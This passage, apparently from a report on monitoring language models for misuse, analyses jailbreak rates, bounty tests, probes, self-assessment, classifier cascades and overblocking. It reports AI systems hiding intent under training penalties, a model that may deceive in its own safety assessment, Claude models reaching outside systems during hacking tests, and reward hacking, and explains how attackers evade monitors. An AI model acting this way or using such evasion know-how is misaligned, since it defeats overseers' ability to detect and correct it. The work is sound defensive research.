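With *q* at 0.56%, the chance of at least one unflagged success is 43% after 100 attempts and 94% after 500. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and 72 of the behaviours had no unflagged success. The replay also suggests that an operator could stop a persistent attacker by closing the account after several flags. The probe flagged about 14 successes for every one it missed, so anyone who simply repeated Shade's attacks would probably set off several alarms before getting through.

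A better attacker can succeed more often against the same defence. Alfano and colleagues compared their own automated attacker with an older automated method on 100 harmful hacking objectives, keeping Beam's defences fixed. The newer attacker achieved half of the objectives when allowed 30 queries for each, whereas the older one needed 131. With 256 queries per objective, the newer attacker achieved 84% and the older one 54%.

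Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical weapons misuse. The chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These public scores may understate the risk from someone who adapts to the newest model, because Gray Swan draws its attacks from public contests, and contestants adapted to the models in those contests.

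### Human attackers against four systems

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues ran a more demanding test, paying people to attack Claude models guarded by four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Participants had live access, so they could see an attempt fail and try something else. They tried to find one prompting strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The largest reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

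Language models graded each answer against a rubric, a list of key pieces of information that the researchers had drawn from answers to the same question by a model without safeguards. An attack succeeded on a question if its answer met at least half as many criteria as the unguarded model's answer did. An attack that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

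The first system had separate input and output classifiers, and the second had the exchange classifier. In the third, a small exchange classifier passed suspicious conversations to a larger one. The fourth used a probe to decide which conversations needed a separate classifier.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million attempts | Rough 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
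| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| System with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The intervals are based on a Poisson distribution, which assumes that discoveries are independent and occur at a constant rate. A single discovery is compatible with an average of about 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing those limits by 0.198 million attempts gives the interval in the last row.

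All four intervals include rates from 10 to 20 per million, so one underlying rate could explain every result. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The counts provide some evidence for the ranking, but they are too small to establish it.

The evidence that the newer designs are better as a group is somewhat stronger. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If their true rate were the same as the first system's, a difference at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time.

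These calculations all understate the uncertainty because attempts are not independent. One participant may send thousands of variations on a single idea. Conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with rubrics, and increased the rewards for universal attacks. These changes probably made participants more effective, which would make the newer systems look weaker than they are. Anthropic also stopped limiting attempts with a fixed allowance of credits, which may have encouraged more careless attempts and had the opposite effect on the rate. The systems also guarded three different Claude models.

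Discovery times are similarly hard to interpret. Four attacks got the first system to answer all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. No participant managed it against the two-stage system, although the five high-risk vulnerabilities there took an average of 33 hours to find. The one high-risk vulnerability found in the system with a probe took 30 hours, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

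Outside the bounty programme, more capable experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's 569,000 attempts had produced no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in similar detail to an unguarded model. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak for the final system.

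Automation may soon make this kind of attack much easier. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compared an automated attacker with participants in bounties against the company's biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

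An outsider might do worse, since a company that tests its own classifiers doesn't risk getting banned. But the result makes hours of human effort a poor measure of how long a defence will last. It also gives defenders a way to find weaknesses in a new classifier before they release it.

Live testing can also expose problems outside the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks. Someone who only runs recorded text through a classifier would miss these. They recommend regular human testing because a team that relies on synthetic benchmarks can overfit its classifiers to them. Governments do some of this testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving American and British government testers access to its systems at various stages of development.

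### What an attack costs the attacker

The kinds of disguise that fooled the older classifiers also make the model less useful to the attacker. In the test by Cunningham and colleagues, one disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other lowered it to 49%.

Each multiple-choice question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first disguise and 49% under the second.

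The loss of accuracy grows when a project depends on several correct answers. If someone needs five answers, each as difficult as these questions, and the errors are independent, Claude would get all five right 22% of the time without a disguise, 2.8% with the milder disguise and 0.4% with the harsher one. An expert might notice a wrong answer and ask again. A novice usually couldn't, so the loss of accuracy protects best against people who depend on the model for expertise.

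This protection may weaken as models improve. A stronger model may be better at handling the disguise and the problem together, and even its degraded answers may be good enough to cause harm.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. These results reflect all of a model's safeguards, including its training to refuse, so they don't show how much the monitors contributed. The differences between models also limit what one company's monitors can achieve, because an attacker can switch to the least protected model that is capable enough.

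### What attackers can learn from each layer

A user whose request is blocked learns that the attempt failed and can adjust the next one. A silent flag doesn't give the user this feedback, because the operator records the case but still delivers the answer. The drawback is that harmful answers also reach the user.

| Layer | What a user can usually observe | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
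| Output or exchange classifier | Whether the answer stopped, and where | The score and the threshold |
| Trace monitor | Any block, and sometimes a summary of the reasoning | The full trace and the monitor's verdict |
| Action monitor | Which tool calls the system refused | The monitor's assessment of the session |
| Probe | Any block that it triggers | The activations and the score |
| Review after the session | Nothing until the operator acts | The flag and the reason for it |

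An attacker learns less from each attempt against a strong defence. The outcome provides one bit of information if the attempt is equally likely to pass or fail, but only about 0.08 bits on average if the system blocks 99% of attempts, because the attacker already expects a block.

Products often give users more detail than this. When a streaming classifier stops an answer, the point where it stops suggests what triggered the classifier, and Anthropic's refusal notice usually names the policy category too. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, it said it would tell users when a request was blocked and send that request to a less capable model. Honest users need this notice because without it they may trust the weaker model's answer as if Fable 5 had written it.

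A defence that always returns an ordinary answer gives the attacker less information about whether an attack worked. In the adaptive test from *Composable Trust for Language Models*, the attacking model had to read each answer and work out whether its planted instruction had survived. Hiding the outcome helps less when a user asks for dangerous information directly, since an expert can often tell whether the answer is useful.

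Like any delayed review, silent flags work best when harm takes many steps, and they are much less useful if a single answer gives the attacker everything they need. Anthropic uses offline monitoring as a further layer behind Fable 5's classifiers to look for misuse that they didn't block.

If the attacker is the model itself, it has access to its own reasoning trace and can learn from refused tool calls during a session. Training can provide much stronger feedback. For example, penalties for suspicious reasoning taught an OpenAI model to hide its intent.

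Users of a hosted model can't read its activations, so they can't directly measure how close they came to setting off a probe. But a probe depends on how the guarded model represents the text. If a false story makes a harmful request look innocent, the model's activations may represent it as innocent, and the probe may miss it. A separate classifier might not make the same mistake.

Even if the model misjudges a user's purpose, it has to understand that a question is about a particular weapon to give a useful answer. A probe for dangerous content may therefore still flag the request when a probe for bad intentions would not.

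Attackers who adapt can evade text classifiers, probes and trace monitors. One possible response is to keep part of the monitor secret. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* proposes a monitor that depends on a secret key, so an attacker who knows the general method still doesn't know the details of the monitor in use. The proposal is meant for attackers who can't query the deployed monitor, so it leaves open how much protection would remain if they could learn its decisions by seeing what gets blocked.

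### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Counting successful attacks doesn't distinguish minor bypasses from dangerous ones. That distinction mattered in practice in June 2026, when Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

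Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, which every model Anthropic tested could also do. The attack had reached what Anthropic calls the safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers therefore gets answers to these requests first, while the most harmful requests remain blocked.

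Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is better evidence of how well the classifier stops repeats of that attack than of how well it would stop new ones.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

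- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** measures how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

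If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, it is at level 0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of its scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise if, for instance, no quick fix exists or attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a large advantage. The same jailbreak would now be at level 0, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

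The scale also accounts for how an attack degrades the model's answers. The capability gain is lower if only some of the outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out. A disguise that gets past every classifier but ruins the model's accuracy would therefore score lower than one that leaves it intact.

Measuring capability gain against other available tools is a sensible way to judge added danger, but it can make a safeguard's failure look unimportant. If a poorly protected model offers the same help for less than $300, jailbreaking a well-protected model gains the attacker little, so the jailbreak scores low. The same technique could become serious if the protected model later gained abilities that others lack.

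Universal jailbreaks are the most serious. In June, Anthropic reported that no tester had found one for Fable 5, but said someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It also said every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones. The company aims to make any remaining jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, and uses a severity scale to help decide which need an urgent response.

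Other companies may adopt a common scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed one modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and set the timetable for fixes on their own. A shared scale would give both sides common terms for that dispute, but would not by itself give testers any say in the final score or the deadline for a fix.

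## Compute, delay and false alarms

A monitor has to check all of a service's traffic to find the few harmful cases, so its drawbacks mostly affect harmless users. It uses compute, can make people wait, and blocks some work it should have allowed. A monitor can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a probe needs very little arithmetic but can delay every token of an answer, while a large language model that reviews sessions overnight uses a lot of compute but delays nobody.

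### What has to wait

When a chat product streams an answer, the operator can show the text while the monitor scores it, hold each token until it is scored, or hold the complete answer until it is scored. Showing the text immediately adds no delay, but users may see harmful text. Holding each token delays the first word slightly, and later words too if the monitor is slower than the model.

Holding back the complete answer until it has been checked causes a much longer delay. Suppose a model starts writing after 0.3 seconds and takes another 12 seconds to finish, and a monitor then needs one second to check the answer. The user waits 13.3 seconds for the first word instead of 0.3, although the monitor runs for only one second.

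Running several checks at the same time shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the compute used. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once while a conversation continues, each built to detect a specific kind of harm. If run together, four classifiers that each take 100 milliseconds would delay an answer by about 100 milliseconds instead of 400.

The software can hold a finished tool call until the monitor has scored it. The agent then has to wait, because its next step depends on the result. If a text monitor takes three seconds per call, a session with 200 calls takes 10 minutes longer. If a simple rule lets 90% of the calls through unchecked, such as those that only read files, the extra time falls to one minute.

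A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can flag an attack before the answer begins. When Alfano and colleagues replayed Shade's 1,282 successful attacks, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 1,171 before Beam began its answer and only 24 during it. If an operator had acted only on the early flags and streamed the answers without checking them, 0.72% of all attempts would have succeeded unflagged, compared with 0.56% if the operator had also used the later flags. Checking each token of the answer before releasing it therefore adds little protection against attacks like these.

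When review comes afterwards, nobody waits for the monitor, but harm can continue until somebody acts, which can take a long time even if the monitor is fast. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

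Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth occurred in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. It found no other case as serious.

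### The Iris probe in a running service

Alfano and colleagues measured how much their probe slows a working system. They ran Beam on four Nvidia B300 GPUs and gave it agent tasks from up to 64 simulated users at once. The probe either shared one of the four GPUs or had a fifth to itself. The user's software released each token only after its score arrived.

| At 64 users | No probe | Probe on a shared GPU | Probe on a fifth GPU |
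|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of output throughput | None | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time to complete a response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |
| Throughput per GPU, compared with no probe | 100% | 95% | 80% |

Throughput is the number of tokens the system produces per second across all users. The last row follows from the first because the fifth GPU adds a quarter to the hardware. Sharing a GPU also raised the median time to the first token by about a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds. At other numbers of users, sharing a GPU reduced throughput by at most 8%.

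The probe's arithmetic is about 0.0015% of Beam's, so it can't account for these delays. The system also has to move activations to the probe, schedule the scoring around the model's work and hold tokens until their scores return. The tests don't separate these effects, and about 0.8 points of the 4.8% came from a slightly longer measuring period. The tests still show that a monitor that does very little arithmetic can add noticeable overhead.

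The fifth GPU nearly eliminated the loss of throughput, but the median response still took 11% longer than without a probe. An operator with spare hardware might accept that. An operator short of GPUs would serve more users by letting the probe share Beam's GPUs, unless a single scoring GPU could handle several copies of Beam, which the tests didn't cover.

Few people in a chat would notice an extra tenth of a second before the first word. For an agent that calls the model 200 times, an extra 0.56 seconds per response adds almost two minutes.

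### Why text monitors need so much compute

A text monitor uses most of its compute to read. If it judges each new passage in context, it must also process everything before it. The sessions in Alfano and colleagues' main test averaged about 19 scored passages. If the passages were equally long and the monitor reprocessed all the earlier text each time, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 passages' worth of text to judge 19.

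Operators can reduce this by storing the results of processing earlier text. Alfano and colleagues assumed that a monitor could reuse stored results for 85% of its input, which leaves the equivalent of about 29 passages to process. Each token may also take more compute in the monitor than in the model it guards. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, and Beam uses 23 billion.

### Self-assessment

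In October 2026, Anthropic introduced a method in which Claude assesses its own conversation right after it responds, which allows a large model to serve as a monitor without processing the conversation again (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*).

As a language model processes a conversation, it stores some of its results for each token to use when processing later tokens. This store, called the KV cache, is still in memory when the answer ends. The system then adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety, and Claude writes a brief assessment. It covers whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it isn't included in the later conversation.

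Suppose Claude assesses a 20,000-token conversation itself, and the instruction and assessment together take 100 tokens. A separate classifier with a tenth of Claude's parameters would have to process all 20,000 tokens, which takes about as much computation as 2,000 tokens on Claude. Self-assessment takes about a twentieth of that. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the compute for real traffic. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7%.

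At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier is itself a prompted language model, so these figures measure agreement between two models and don't account for harm that both miss.

Claude learned the task from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have learned to miss the same things that model misses. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format, reaching the right verdict and categories, noting refusals correctly, and assigning a priority close to the one Mythos Preview gave.

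Self-assessment works better in larger models. In a comparison of four model sizes, 凤凰网 reports, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. The method also seems to extend to kinds of harm it wasn't trained on. When the researchers removed all examples of hacking or fraud from the training data, recall on those subjects hardly fell. This is an advantage over an ordinary probe, which needs labelled examples of each kind of harm.

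The method is much worse at stopping attacks as they happen. When Anthropic tested it as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) attributes this to the feedback that blocking gives attackers. Blocking would also make the method less appealing, because users would have to wait for the answer and then for its assessment.

Anthropic therefore uses the assessments for later review. Every day, its system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to the safety team. Grouping makes a 1% false positive rate more tolerable. A customer with 100 harmless conversations a day would average one false flag a day but, if errors were independent, would get five or more on only about 0.3% of days. A toxicologist whose ordinary work resembles misuse would get false flags far more often.

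Since June, this review has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. It found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it led the company to a group that was using Claude Code to automate investment scams in which the criminals first win the victim's trust. The method suits these cases well because a monitor has many chances to detect an account that breaks the rules thousands of times.

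### When a model judges itself

O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that self-assessment creates a circular dependency because the model judges the exchange with the same weights it used to respond, and with the attacker's framing still in context. A small separate classifier may understand less, but it hasn't been exposed to whatever led the main model to cooperate.

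How much this matters probably depends on how the attack worked. If an attacker got Claude to help with something it recognised as harmful, the new instruction may be enough to make Claude report it. If Claude believed a false story about a school project, it will probably still believe the story when it gets the new instruction.

The problem is more serious when the model itself misbehaves. Self-assessment has recorded Claude, working as an agent, doing things the user hadn't authorised, so it can catch a model that oversteps openly. But a model that deceives its user in an answer could also deceive the operator in the assessment.

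Self-assessment could also fail without deception. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it reviewed for METR. A model that thought an action was justified when it took it may be even more likely to approve of it afterwards. A self-assessment that reports no misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, and an operator still needs a monitor that doesn't depend on the model's honesty. O'Shei expects companies to keep fixed controls that a model can't argue its way past.

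### How false alarms add up

A small false positive rate per step can add up to a large one per session, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags a harmless 200-step session at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

| False positive rate per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
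|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

The monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per step, or one in 20,000, to flag only 1% of harmless 200-step sessions. A developer would need about 60,000 harmless cases to set that threshold with 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gave 59 for a 5% rate.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. If a monitor reacts to code that handles passwords, a programmer building a login page may set it off many times in a day, while most users never do. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the share of harmless 200-step sessions flagged could range from 0.1%, if every step in those sessions raised a false alarm, to 20%, if no session had more than one. Clustering reduces the number of people affected, but the same people keep getting interrupted.

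An operator who sets thresholds on whole sessions doesn't have to guess how errors cluster. Alfano and colleagues did this because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. Their probe scored every token, and the longest session in their coding test had about a million tokens. If token errors were independent, limiting false alarms to 1% of sessions that long would require no more than one false flag per 100 million tokens.

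Even with a threshold set on sessions, the false alarm rate varies with the kind of traffic. At the same setting, the Iris probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, 2.5% of harmless sessions from the company's automated attacker and 6.9% of harmless sessions from deployment data. It also flagged 19% of harmless sessions supplied by Gray Swan, though that figure is very uncertain. A stricter setting reduced the false alarm rate on deployment sessions to 1.3%, but it also reduced recall on harmful deployment sessions from 92.5% to 72.7%.

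### What overblocking cost users of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave the cybersecurity classifiers a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch and blocked almost all questions about biology. When a classifier fired, the system usually sent the request to a less capable model, which was initially Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the system would initially block some harmless requests.

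The effects reached well beyond specialists. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the weaker model the day after launch, though it soon got a normal response. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several testing organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the hand-over rate was 100%, so a score there might have reflected Opus 4.8 more than Fable 5. Some testers also withheld their prompts because of Anthropic's new data retention policy.

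The loudest complaints were about Anthropic's plan to secretly lower the quality of answers for people who seemed to be developing advanced language models. Critics said this would undermine academic research and make it hard to trust any of the company's releases. The day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to openly hand such requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

The critics had a good case, because a user who knows that a classifier has fired can rephrase the question, complain or use another product. If the user doesn't know, the operator never hears about the false alarm.

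After Amazon reported a bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier that raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, which are among the most common uses of these models. The classifier therefore interrupted users more often to close a gap that had given attackers little help, although it may also stop related attacks that would have helped them more.

Anthropic has made more progress in biology, where an update in August cut hand-overs by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). With advice from internal and outside experts, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier on newly generated data. People who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology should now get Fable 5's own answer much more often.

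A percentage reduction doesn't show how large the problem was before the update or how much of it remains. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still "generally" flags harmful and ambiguous research, but gave no figure for how much it misses.

Better classifiers can't remove all of these errors, because some harmless research looks just like harmful research. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Fable 5 still routes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

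Much of the overblocking resulted from a choice to block a broad range of content. In January, *Constitutional Classifiers++* had reported a system that refused only 0.05% of production traffic, but its policy covered a narrower range. Anthropic defends the broad launch policy by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. That is reasonable for people who rarely ask about biology, who got a better model sooner, but the policy overblocked biologists. They need a different remedy from the one that helped people with questions about protein, and Anthropic offers them a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified professionals access to Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology.

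## How to combine the layers in deployment

Suppose an operator has two monitors for the same kind of harm. One catches 90% of harmful exchanges, the other catches 80%, and each flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The operator can act when either monitor flags an exchange or only when both do.

If their errors are independent, both monitors miss a harmful exchange 10% × 20% = 2% of the time, so acting on either flag gives 98% recall. The false positive rate nearly doubles, to about 0.2%. Waiting for both flags lowers recall to 90% × 80% = 72%, but it also cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% × 0.1%, or 0.0001%. In a service with 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, the difference is large:

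| Rule | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitor alone | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Either monitor fires | 98 | about 2,000 | 5% |
| Both monitors fire | 72 | about 1 | 99% |

Some of the extra recall from the "either" rule comes from tolerating more false alarms. The better monitor alone would also catch more than 90% if the operator lowered its threshold until it flagged 0.2% of harmless exchanges. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 0.1%, the operator has to tighten each monitor to about 0.05%, which lowers recall somewhat.

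The "both" rule makes sense only for harm that both monitors can detect. For example, a probe and an exchange classifier may each detect a nerve agent recipe. But in the backup example, an output classifier has nothing to flag, so a system that required both it and the action monitor to raise a flag would never catch the upload. Layers that cover different harms need the "either" rule, and each layer adds false alarms. Ten independent layers, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, would together flag about 1% of harmless exchanges.

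An ensemble can also average the monitors' scores. A very high score from one monitor can then outweigh a slightly low score from the other, which neither of the simple rules allows.

### When monitors make the same mistakes

Real monitors' errors are rarely independent. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares of harmful exchanges that each monitor misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

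*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

With the figures above, this is 0.02 + 0.12*ρ*. The correlation can't exceed about 0.67 here, because the better monitor misses only 10% of cases. At that limit, the weaker monitor misses everything the better one misses, so adding it doesn't raise recall. The same formula works for false alarms, with false positive rates in place of miss rates.

| Correlation of errors | Recall, either fires | Recall, both fire | False positives, either fires | False positives, both fire |
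|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 72% | 0.20% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 73% | 0.19% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 78% | 0.15% | 0.05% |

The last column changes most, with a correlation of only 0.1 multiplying the false alarms under the "both" rule by a hundred. The correlation is probably at least that high in practice, because a toxicologist's harmless question is hard for almost any monitor to distinguish from a poisoner's. An operator who multiplies two published false positive rates will therefore expect far too few false alarms.

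Monitors tend to fail on the same inputs when they share training data, come from the same base model or read the same misleading text. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how monitors ranked recorded attacks on Anthropic's models, two text classifiers of different sizes agreed more than a probe and a text classifier did. The probe had learned from another text classifier's labels, which gave it no independent idea of harm, so the difference probably came from its reading the model's activations instead of text.

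Averaging the probe's score with that of the larger text classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair takes more compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for scoring, which inflates the results. But equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones for the probe and the text classifier, so the choice of weights explains little of that pair's improvement. A larger caveat is that two monitors that rank the attacks similarly overall may not make the same errors at a given threshold.

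Google DeepMind's results also suggest that probes and text monitors have different weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues tested their selected probe and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash on several kinds of request for help with cyberattacks:

| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Older jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
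| Conversations that turn harmful over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests that a model rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

There is less evidence on misbehaviour, but Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that trace monitors missed. A second monitor is therefore usually more useful if it uses different information from the first, even if it scores slightly worse on its own.

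### What a cascade costs

Running two monitors on everything costs the sum of both. A cascade runs the cheap monitor on everything and the expensive one only on what the cheap one passes up. If the cheap monitor costs a fraction *c* of the expensive one and escalates a share *e* of the traffic, the total is

*c* + *e*

times the cost of running the expensive monitor on everything.

Anthropic's earlier cascade used two text classifiers. The small one read all the traffic, used about a third as much compute as the large one, and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of that total, so improving the large classifier or escalating less would have saved little compared with making the small classifier more efficient.

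A probe uses almost no compute, so if it escalates 5.5% of traffic, the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

The formula is only approximate. Cunningham and colleagues report that the text cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier it replaced, but that a factor of 3 came from using a more efficient large classifier. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, while the formula gives 2.3. The gap may arise because escalated exchanges are longer than average, so that 10% of exchanges contain more than 10% of the text.

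A cascade can also miss harm that its second, more compute-intensive monitor would have caught. If that monitor makes the final decision, the system catches only harm that both monitors flag. If the first monitor escalates 80% of harmful exchanges, no later stage can raise recall above 80%. The operator therefore sets the first monitor's threshold low, since an escalated user only waits for a second check instead of being refused an answer. Anthropic set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its recorded attacks.

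Developers also differ over what the first, lower-compute monitor should look for. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their approach, which looks for jailbreak attempts from the start, with an OpenAI design whose first classifier checks only whether the text is about biology. A topic filter should be hard to fool with a false story about the user's purpose, since the topic stays the same. But it also escalates harmless questions from biology students, which gives the higher-compute monitor more text to check.

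Kramár and colleagues let the probe settle clear cases in both directions. Their cascade has two thresholds, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below *τ*₁, the prompt passes.
- If the score is at or above *τ*₂, the system treats the prompt as an attack.
- If the score is in between, a language model decides.

Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending Flash more prompts than the best setting made the results worse, because Flash's answers then replaced probe answers that were more often right. Flash was also a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

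The error bars in this experiment are wide and mostly overlap, so it gives weak grounds for reusing the 8% figure. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that a cascade must lose accuracy to save compute.

### Anthropic's production system

The system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines a cascade with an ensemble. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score crosses a threshold, an exchange classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation, and the system combines the two logits:

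*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 4, which is strong evidence of harm, and the classifier gives −2, which is weak evidence against it. The combined logit is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, or a 79% probability of harm. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, the result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or 33%. Because the weights are nearly equal, the more extreme score decides the sign of the result in both cases, and neither monitor always overrides the other. In a plain cascade, the classifier's negative logit would have cleared both exchanges.

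Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, with monitors scoring live conversations but not interfering in them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the combined score would have refused 0.05%. More than 99% of escalated exchanges would therefore have gone ahead, and their users would have noticed at most a short delay. Anthropic compares escalation to passing a case to a manager instead of turning the customer away.

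Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs that they put in front of human attackers:

| System | Compute, relative to separate classifiers | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
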